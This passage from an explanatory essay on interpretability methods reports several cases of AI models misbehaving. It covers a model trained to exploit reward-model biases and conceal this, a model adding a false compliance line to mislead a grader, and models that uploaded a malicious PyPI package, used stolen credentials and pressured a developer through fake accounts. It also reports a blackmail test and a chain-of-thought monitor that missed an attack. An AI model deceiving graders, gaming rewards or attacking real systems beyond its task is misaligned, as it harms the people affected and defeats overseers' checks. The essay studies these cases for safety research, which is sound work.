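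The model that recommended chocolate for a soup was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its makers had given it this motive in two stages. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study that found 52 biases shared by all reward models. They then trained it to exploit 47 of those biases in its replies and to hide that it was doing so. Some of the biases are harmless, like the one for chocolate, but one discourages the model from advising people to see a doctor.

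Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate this model. They ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it didn't know about the earlier research on the model. The agent could talk to the model, and in different runs it also had a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a tool for searching the training data. The agent won if its report went beyond listing the model's odd habits and showed that the model knew they were documented biases of reward models.

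Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives the success rates. Without access to the training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder won between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the natural language autoencoder on the reply and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

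The tool helped, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time, and they didn't find significantly more of the model's habits with it. When they could search the text from the first stage of training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once, and the autoencoder didn't help them further. The autoencoder did help when they could search all the training data, because they looked mostly at the later stages, where the study didn't appear.

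The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found features for reward-model bias. An investigator of a new model wouldn't have that advantage. The output of autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

The verbalizer also began as a copy of the altered model, so it too had learned about the Oxford study. When it describes a recipe as exploiting a known bias, it may be reading that from the activation, or it may only be recognising the chocolate and recalling the study. An auditor looking for the planted motive can use the description either way. But if the verbalizer was recalling the study, its description doesn't show that the model was thinking about reward models while it wrote the recipe. Researchers could test this by running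 the same verbalizer on activations from an unaltered Claude 3.5 Haiku writing a recipe with chocolate.

A planted motive is probably easier to find than one that develops by itself. The invented documents gave this motive a name, a history and a list of symptoms, in words the verbalizer could repeat. If a model gradually learned to sound confident because confident answers scored well, its training data might contain no description of that habit. Its "motive" might also be many small tendencies with no single idea behind them, and nobody would have a known answer to check the auditor's report against. Anthropic calls the audit "a toy model of misalignment" and says it reads the results cautiously.

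### How often the descriptions are wrong about the text

Researchers always know what text produced an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to measure how often the descriptions for Opus 4.6 are false. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out every claim about the text that it could verify, sort the claims by how specific they were, and check each one against the text.

About 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, a thematic claim might be that the text concerns the Joseon dynasty. One false claim was that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of that dynasty. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text's subject. The error rate stayed about the same throughout training.

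True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of nearby tokens. A made-up example shows how much this could help. Suppose 28% of the names in the descriptions are right, and right names recur at the next token 60% of the time, compared with 20% for wrong names. Out of 1,000 names, 168 of the 280 right ones and 144 of the 720 wrong ones would recur, so a name that recurs would be right about 54% of the time (168 out of 312).

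If the name appeared at a third token as well, the figure would rise to about 78%, but only if mistakes at different tokens were unrelated. They probably aren't, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so whatever causes the verbalizer's mistake at one token can cause another at the next. A repeated claim deserves more confidence than one that appears once, but less than it would if the readings were independent.

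Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and passed the shortened descriptions to the reconstructor. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

All these rates are for claims about the text. A reader can check "the customer is asking about a refund" against the conversation, but can't check "the assistant wants to hide the delay" that way. Claims about thinking could be more accurate than claims about quotations, because an activation doesn't have to store every word. But the verbalizer learned to write claims about thinking from another model's guesses, which could make them less accurate.

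### Starting from false summaries

Researchers outside Anthropic tested how much depends on those guesses. They trained natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and changed only the summaries that Claude writes for the first stage of training. In one version, they told Claude to write summaries in which every statement was related to the text but false. For an advertisement about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

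After training, they took 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the claims in each description were "plausible", meaning true of the text.

| Summaries used at the start | Variance explained after the first stage | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after the first stage | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

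The version that started from false summaries rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The main training made the false-start version's claims only slightly more truthful and made the normal version's claims less truthful. This supports the warning that nothing in the training rewards truth. Any truth in the descriptions seems to come mostly from the summaries at the start.

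The researchers suggest two reasons why false descriptions could work so well. First, even when told to write nonsense, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the reconstructor seems to rely most on that word. An autoencoder they trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which is about the last token, reached 0.67. Second, the false claims may have depended on the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn to decode.

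Training does remove some kinds of error. In another version, the researchers ended every summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer first learned to repeat it, then dropped it completely within the first 12% of the main training. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, that almost disappeared too. Such remarks take up space and don't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another, but a false claim that varies with the text can help it and so can survive training.

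This experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, which was already a dated model, and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own setup for it. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 describes activations much more truthfully, even though it explains less of their variation (0.61). Perhaps describing an activation truthfully is easier for a larger model than maintaining a code. The Qwen results don't show whether a false start would do as much harm to an autoencoder for a leading model, but they do rule out using a good reconstruction score as evidence that the descriptions are true.

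### Looking for the working behind an answer

Another group tested whether the descriptions could show silent reasoning. They gave about 900 competition maths problems to Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B and made the models answer immediately. They ran the autoencoders released for these models on the activation at the last token before the answer. A good description would mention a sensible method, the intermediate values the model calculated and the answer it was about to give. The group knew which methods and values led to the answer but couldn't know which method a model had used.

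Gemma answered only 15% of the problems correctly and Llama 18%. Many of their answers may have been guesses with little reasoning behind them, so the researchers concentrated on the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama each got 45 right. Even on these problems, the descriptions didn't reliably predict the answer. They often included it among several other numbers with nothing to distinguish it, though the model may not have reached an answer by that layer.

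Some descriptions included both the correct formula and the correct answer. One problem asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), which is 14/7, or 2. The description for Gemma mentioned the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer 2. Another problem asked how many diagonals an octagon has. The description gave the general formula, n(n − 3)/2, and the answer, 20, but neither of the intermediate values, 5 and 40. Gemma may have used the formula, or it may have retrieved a memorized answer and associated the formula with it.

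Even in the slope example, the verbalizer may have recovered only the problem and the answer from the activation, then generated the steps between them itself. It is a copy of a capable language model, so it could write "14/7" whether or not the original model had calculated it. The descriptions were also more convincing when the model's answer was right, which fits this explanation because plausible steps are easier to generate for a right answer than for a wrong one.

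Some evidence points the other way. Many descriptions contained correct intermediate values even though they garbled the problem too badly for anyone to solve it from them. This suggests that the values came from the activation, unless the verbalizer recovers more of the problem than it writes down. The group proposed testing this by giving a language model only the problem and the answer, having it invent many descriptions, and counting how many attempts it needs before one rebuilds the activation as well as the real description does. If a few attempts are enough, the real description is no evidence of reasoning.

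For now, the reconstructions are too rough to support the stronger reading. On the easy problems that Qwen answered correctly, only 10 of 39 reconstructions were closer to the true activation than a fixed list of numbers based on the average over the problems. The reconstructions for Qwen also hardly changed when the researchers changed the key number in a problem, and a description that loses that number can't be a dependable record of a calculation with it.

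Wrong answers are a better test because a description with invented working would tend to lead to the right answer. Gemma gave 763 wrong answers, and only two of the descriptions gave a fairly clear account of the mistake. One of these problems asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 both have factors other than 1 and themselves. The answer is 6 (65 and 63), but Gemma said 561. According to the description, Gemma was looking for the smallest "pseudoprime" and had Carmichael numbers in mind, the smallest of which is 561. When the researchers edited the description to state the real problem and added the resulting direction to the activation, Gemma corrected its answer.

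This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because edits made for different problems also corrected this answer 17% of the time. Across 65 promising problems, a problem's own edit corrected the answer in 11 cases, and an edit from a randomly chosen other problem did so in 10. Disturbing the activation with an edit was often enough to produce the right answer, regardless of the edit's content. An edit from another problem is a stricter comparison than the random direction in the experiment on odd numbers, because it is also the kind of direction that the reconstructor produces.

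All three models are much less capable than the leading ones. Models that do more silent reasoning would give the verbalizer more to describe, and better autoencoders might describe it more accurately. But a more capable verbalizer would also be better at inventing reasoning steps, so a stronger model's description could be more convincing without being more reliable.

### Did the pressure change the answer?

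A company often needs to know what caused an assistant's decision, such as whether a customer's loud complaint led it to grant a refund. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, Sood tested whether two smaller autoencoders, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model, report such causes. Sood asked each model every question twice, once plainly and once with pressure towards one answer, such as a user's opinion or a claim that most people had chosen option C. If the answer moved to the favoured option, the pressure had changed it.

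Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words in the descriptions. The table gives its AUC scores for survey questions that have no correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the classifier tried to tell from the description | Score |
|---|---|
| Which answer the model gave | 0.992 |
| Which answer the pressure favoured | 0.814 |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.601 |

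The descriptions mentioned the pressure and the answer but contained very little information about whether one had caused the other. They did better on a second set of questions (0.829 to 0.920), but that set contained only 32 distinct claims, so similar wording may have helped the classifier.

The activations contained at least some of the missing information, since a probe trained on them beat the descriptions by 0.06 to 0.28. To find out why the verbalizer left it out, Sood added to each description a sentence stating whether the user's opinion had influenced the model. The reconstructor did no better with the true sentence than with its opposite, so training had not rewarded the verbalizer for mentioning the cause.

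Sood also found a weakness in how many researchers grade descriptions, which is to have a language model read them and decide what they contain. Sood planted an unusual word in every description of a run in which the pressure had worked, and in none of the others. A judge that noticed the word could have scored perfectly, but the language model missed it. When a language model finds no sign of influence in a description, it may therefore have overlooked one.

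### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

Sood could run a model again without the pressure to find out what it would have said. A developer has no such check for whether a model believes it is being tested. The model's statements can't settle the question, since it may suspect a test without saying so. For example, one of Anthropic's tests checks whether Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, it declined without mentioning any suspicion, but the autoencoder's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

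Because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't check such a description against the belief itself, they changed things that ought to make the belief stronger or weaker and looked at whether the descriptions changed to match. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies and had a language model read the description for each. They counted the transcript as aware if even one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model's grades 97% of the time.

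The researchers first compared 16 kinds of test with real use. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using Claude for programming, the method flagged two, both of them conversations about designing tests. They took this 4% as a rough measure of background noise. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's summary gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during programming, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, and less than 1% on ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

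The 5% threshold is low. With two flags in 50 transcripts, the true background rate for programming could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Rates of 16% and 26% are more persuasive than the count of 10 out of 16, especially since the rate in ordinary conversations is very low.

The method also counted some descriptions as awareness when they only identified a question's format, such as "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of hard science questions). A model can recognise a benchmark-style question without suspecting that anyone is judging its character. In a safety test, only that suspicion is likely to affect whether good behaviour is genuine.

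In the second experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model with a direction for being tested, which they found by comparing two prompts, as Anthropic had done for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On all six tests they tried, adding the direction made the autoencoder's descriptions mention testing more often, and subtracting it made them mention testing less often. This shows that the autoencoder responds to the direction, but it is weaker evidence about what the model believes, because the researchers had put the idea of a test into the activations that the autoencoder was describing.

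The third experiment avoids that problem. The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound more like real requests. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had "just synthesized" a compound and wanted help identifying it. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The rewrites changed the format as well as the realism, so some of the fall may have happened only because the prompts no longer looked like exam questions.

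The three results agree and have different weaknesses, so together they are reasonable evidence that the descriptions track something related to the model's suspicion. They don't show how strong the suspicion is. A measured awareness of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test, or that it suspects a test in 20% of conversations. The figure depends heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample. The next table shows the chance of flagging a transcript if each description has the same small, independent chance of mentioning a test.

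| Chance that one description mentions a test | 10 tokens sampled | 50 tokens sampled | 200 tokens sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |

The same model could score 10% or 87% on the same test, depending on a number the researchers chose. They acknowledge that combining 50 tokens in this way is arbitrary and say the measure is best for comparing tests or conditions.

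The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 voiced its suspicion more often than the descriptions showed it. The researchers sampled only fifty tokens from a reply that runs to thousands, so they usually missed the passage where the model wrote about being tested. That passage is the nearest thing to a known answer in these experiments, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to it didn't mention a test.

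Developers could also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with this. The question prompts the model to review the whole conversation and connect clues it had not connected while answering, and a deceptive model could lie. A verbalizer receives only one activation, so it has less opportunity to infer something new, though the maths problems suggest that it may still infer a good deal.

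### Replies in the wrong language

Anthropic has also used these descriptions to explain particular failures, and some of its explanations have much better support than others. The best supported is about the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English messages in Russian and other languages. The researchers looked at five transcripts, each with a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model switched to it, and they hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

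In the Russian case, the user's mention of vodka doesn't fully explain the reply, because references to Russian began before that word and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts into English for the training data and left the replies in the original language, which would teach the model to look for a user's "real" language. They searched the data and found examples of this.

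The descriptions helped the researchers work out what to search for, but the explanation no longer depends on trusting them, since anyone with access to the data can read the faulty examples. Retraining the model without those examples would further test whether they caused the switches.

### An ignored result and a false flag

In pre-release tests of Opus 4.6, researchers asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a programming tool. The answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had disagreed. It may have hidden the discrepancy on purpose, or it may have worked out the answer before using the tool and given its output little attention.

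The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 while reading the question and looked back at that result when it answered. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy as it answered but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

They checked this with an attribution graph, which showed a feature for "ends in 91" active on the original problem and a feature for "ends in 92" active on the tool's output. The model drew on both, but more strongly on the first. This is good evidence that the model had calculated the answer beforehand. The graph is much weaker evidence that the model had no plan to deceive. That claim rests mainly on where the word "deception" did and didn't appear in the descriptions.

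In a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, the descriptions used stronger words about intent but had less corroboration. The model's instructions prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Nothing it wrote explained why. The descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

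Anyone can see the macro and the false line, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the line. Still, the model might have written it out of habit, without representing a grader, because scripts containing claims of compliance had scored well in training. Only the descriptions distinguish this explanation from one in which the model was reasoning about a grader. The experiment in which an edit from "reward" to "penalty" changed Opus 4.6's choice of number shows that a Claude model can respond to a reward without mentioning it. But that experiment used a different model and a different task, so it can't confirm what Mythos Preview was thinking about the macro. The evidence fits the research paper's wording, that the descriptions "suggest" the model was reasoning about a grader, better than the wording in Anthropic's summary, that they "revealed" it was thinking about how to avoid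 detection.

### Investigating real attacks

After Anthropic's models attacked real systems in 2026, the company first explained that the models seemed to have believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, after a longer investigation with several methods.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

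The investigators edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted the model from different points. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed single results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier conversation, and these were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The evidence could therefore be interpreted correctly, and the model's reasoning during the attack seems to have been biased towards carrying on.

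When the investigators asked the model about its actions afterwards, its answers were inconsistent. It admitted possible harm more readily when they told it that no outside observer would see the reply. The readings of its activations were the least important evidence, and they gave only weak support for the idea that its statements didn't match its internal state.

Anthropic's main conclusion about this incident would therefore stand without the internal readings. The same is largely true of the other models. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised this, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model concluded that it was operating on a copy of the entire internet, later realised that it wasn't, and stopped at once. When the investigators reran it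 from earlier points, it usually kept attacking, so they think the real run may have ended well by luck. The internal readings gave weak signs that this model had been explaining away the evidence so that it could continue.

The investigation also found that relying on written reasoning can be dangerous in practice. A new chain-of-thought monitor that Anthropic ran on the transcripts would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. Reading the activations might have caught the mismatch between them and the written reasoning, but a weak signal that investigators find after weeks of study is not enough to stop an attack.

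A later case concerned evaluation awareness itself. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found that newer models behaved better, but they disagree about whether this is because of improved training or a greater awareness of being tested.

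Anthropic's replication of the PyPI incident has the same ambiguity. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

Comparing how much awareness was measured in the old and new models wouldn't settle the disagreement, because each model needs its own autoencoder, and each autoencoder may miss a different share of the model's suspicion that it is being tested. A more direct test would be to subtract the direction for being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeat the exercise. If the newer models then attacked as often as Mythos 5, and subtracting unrelated directions of the same size didn't have this effect, awareness of being tested would probably explain more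 of their better behaviour than training would.

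## Whether several accounts fit the same computation

Premise 5 is that the decoding that passes the check is the only one that fits. Suppose a refund assistant's activation at some token were just two numbers, (1, 1). If the direction (1, 0) stands for "refund" and (0, 1) for "delay", both concepts are present at strength 1. But we could also use the directions (1/√2, 1/√2) and (1/√2, −1/√2), and label the first "delayed refund". The activation then contains only that concept, at strength √2, and we can rebuild it exactly from either description.

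Sparsity might decide between them. For (1, 1), "delayed refund" is the sparser description, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) each need only one direction in the first description and two in the second. Suppose 45% of activations are (1, 1) and the rest are (1, 0) or (0, 1). The averages per activation, ignoring minus signs, are:

| Directions | Active concepts | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund" and "delay" | 1.45 | 1.45 |
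| "Delayed refund" and the direction at right angles to it | 1.55 | 1.41 |

A penalty on the number of active concepts favours "refund" and "delay", while a penalty on their total strength favours "delayed refund". Researchers use both kinds of penalty, so the answer here would depend on which they chose. If the two concepts always occurred together, the data would contain even less evidence for choosing between these accounts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that no method trained only to rebuild activations can reliably separate such concepts without further assumptions.

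How the model uses the activation is better evidence. If a later neuron responds to the second number alone and makes the model apologise, "delay" is a concept the model uses. If the neuron activates only when the two numbers add up to more than 1.5, "delayed refund" fits better. A model could have both neurons, and then each description would be right about part of the computation. Researchers can also try new inputs. A conversation about a delayed train should produce (0, 1) and an apology if the model has a separate concept of delay.

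### Matching an algorithm to a network

The same question arises for whole algorithms. Under a formal standard called causal abstraction, a high-level algorithm describes a network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network's activations so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations. Replacing "Texas" with "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku was an informal test of this kind.

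*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". One candidate algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Researchers can test whether the network uses this algorithm with activation patching. They take the activations that supposedly hold the variable from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, and copy them into the network as it processes the original sentence. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change from "Juana" to "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

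An algorithm that scores 100% predicts what the network does under the swaps the researchers tried, but a different algorithm might also score 100%.

### Thousands of accounts of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for rival accounts of the same computation in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right one is, and outputs 1 if either is true.

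The researchers first listed every circuit in the network and ran each one with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values matched the activations of each circuit's neurons. On average, a circuit had 536 consistent interpretations. They also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithms to neurons. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched the network with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, in 159 ways altogether.

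These counts exaggerate the disagreement. The same algorithm in a different group of neurons counts as a different account, and a circuit with a spare connection presumably counts separately from the same circuit without it. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few cases that could show an account to be wrong. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of accounts fell, at least up to four gates.

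The number of interpretations rose steeply with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. A language model has far more neurons, which could allow more interpretations, but also far more behaviour to explain, which could rule some out. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

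### Why more interventions help

Several accounts can fit the same computation partly because networks often do the same thing in more than one way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique that treats interpretability as a branch of statistics, gives a minimal example. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If a researcher tests a circuit by switching off everything outside it, A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does B alone.

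Forcing one neuron to 1 while the input is 0 shows the difference:

| | Normal output | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Account with only A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Account with only B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Account with both | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the account with both neurons predicts every result. A researcher who preferred simpler accounts would not have chosen it, because the accounts with one neuron are simpler and fit the normal output equally well. Those two accounts are also equally simple, since A and B play identical roles, so the researcher couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

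The six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favour words starting with a vowel show that this kind of redundancy occurs in real models. We knew which two neurons to force in the example, but the remedy is harder to apply in a language model, where the redundant parts may be in different layers and may matter only in some contexts. Each new intervention can rule out wrong accounts, but researchers can't easily tell when they have tried enough interventions.

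### When the map does the work

Researchers who test an algorithm also have to decide how its variables may correspond to activations. They could require each variable to be a group of neurons, or allow it to be a set of directions found by rotating the activation. They could also allow any reversible function, however complicated, to relate the activations to the variables.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the last option makes the test nearly useless because, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that also solves it. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it.

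Roughly, if an activation preserves the whole input, a complicated enough function can use it to calculate the value of any variable in any algorithm. When researchers swap in a different value for that variable, the function can be set up to return an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The function then carries out the algorithm, and the network only supplies the input and outputs the answer.

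They also showed that such functions can be learned in practice. They tested the algorithm for sentences like the one about the mango on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complicated map, interchange-intervention accuracy was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. The map also worked well on the two smallest trained models, even though these had never learned the task.

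*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this result to an old argument in philosophy. Putnam and John Searle argued that on a naive view of computation, almost any physical system could count as running almost any program, because we can match its states to the program's states however we like. Many people assumed that requirements about cause and effect would prevent this. Causal abstraction has such requirements, but Sutter and colleagues' proof suggests they aren't enough unless we also limit the matching.

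Limiting the map to rotations helps because a rotation can do very little computation. With rotations, accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly as the model learned the task and was close to perfect only at the end of training. There is also reason to think that directions matter in the model's own computation. Attention heads and MLPs both begin by taking something close to dot products of the residual stream, so a later layer can read information stored along a direction in one step. Extracting information that only a complicated function can recover would take more computation.

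This is a good reason to start with directions, although some concepts don't fit them. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their intuition that the results with rotations are more informative. The limit also doesn't guarantee a unique account, because the two sets of directions for (1, 1) differ only by a rotation and a reflection.

Testing on new examples is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. The map seems to have memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a general variable.

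Natural language autoencoders use much more powerful maps than rotations, which may partly explain why the version that started from false summaries worked so well.

### Dictionaries that change with the starting values

Sparse autoencoders can only find directions, and different training runs still produce different sets of them. Training starts from random numbers determined by a "seed". If a model had one true list of features and the method found it, changing the seed should change only the order of the list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by varying only the seed.

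The researchers paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the features pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. For the smaller Pythia 160M, dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42%. When the researchers trained nine Pythia dictionaries from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight.

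Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in the titles of US Supreme Court cases, though on average they were harder to interpret than the shared ones. Two dictionaries can therefore differ without contradicting each other, because each may have picked out different patterns in the activations. They might also divide the same pattern differently, with one using separate features for "refund" and "delay" and the other a single feature for "delayed refund". We can't tell from the overlap figures how common each case is.

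The overlap also depends on the method. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on total feature strength overlapped more than those that allowed a fixed number of active features. Earlier studies that used such a penalty had found over 90% agreement in small dictionaries for GPT-2. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model really uses.

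For someone investigating a refund assistant, a feature that appears with every seed is better evidence than one that appears with only one. It still isn't proof, because the dictionaries share the same training data and penalty, and could all be wrong in the same way.

### Interventions through unused pathways

Interventions are supposed to show which features the model really uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, found that an intervention can change the output exactly as predicted by a route that the model doesn't normally take. Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives, using three hidden units. We can call them "unread", "idle" and "working":

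| Unit | Value when the input is x | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Unread | x | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 2 |
| Working | x | 1 |

An input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. If we copy the working unit's value from the second run into the first, the output changes from 1 to 5, as it should.

Now suppose we swap along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which mixes the unread and idle units. The strength along this direction is 1/√2 in the first run and 5/√2 in the second. Raising the first value to the second adds (2, 2, 0) to the first activation, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, so this swap works as well as the first one. But the idle unit is always 0 in normal runs. The swap works only because the intervention uses the difference in the unread unit to change the idle unit, which affects the output.

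Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about the mango. They searched an MLP layer for a direction that controlled which name the model chose, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little to the task. Swapping along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. Swapping the entire layer increased that preference by 8%, which would be very strange if the layer normally carried the information. When they kept only the part of the direction that later layers could read, the reduction was 13.5%.

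A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Swapping along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so the model usually switched to the wrong one. Swapping only the readable part of the direction reduced the preference by 127.5%, and swapping the whole stream reduced it by 123.6%. The checks are therefore useful in practice, though a large effect on the output isn't enough evidence by itself.

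Makelov and colleagues also showed that edits like the one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome are approximately equivalent to interventions along a single direction. Such an edit could probably succeed in many MLP layers, whether or not they store the fact, by opening a pathway that is normally idle. Its success is therefore poor evidence about where the model keeps its knowledge.

### The reply to the illusion

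Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test for readable parts to the small network's working unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Only a fifth of the effect remained, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure depends on scaling, because removing part of a direction also shortens it. If we restore its length to 1, the output is 5 again, but the same is true of the mixed direction. Without rescaling, the mixed direction gives 2.6, which is better than the working unit's result. Either way, the test doesn't single out the working unit, so Wu and colleagues are right that it can't identify the true account of this network.

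They go further and suggest that there may be no single true account of the network. Just as x equals x − x + x, we can describe the network as copying its input once, or as copying it along several directions whose effects partly cancel. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because rotating the hidden units makes the mixed direction play the role of the working one. But they think the distinction is real in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to blend separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

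Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The swap in the MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components can share a signal, so one that moves the model halfway to a different answer is important. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiments on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues would expect such a direction to fail on any other pair, and they recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

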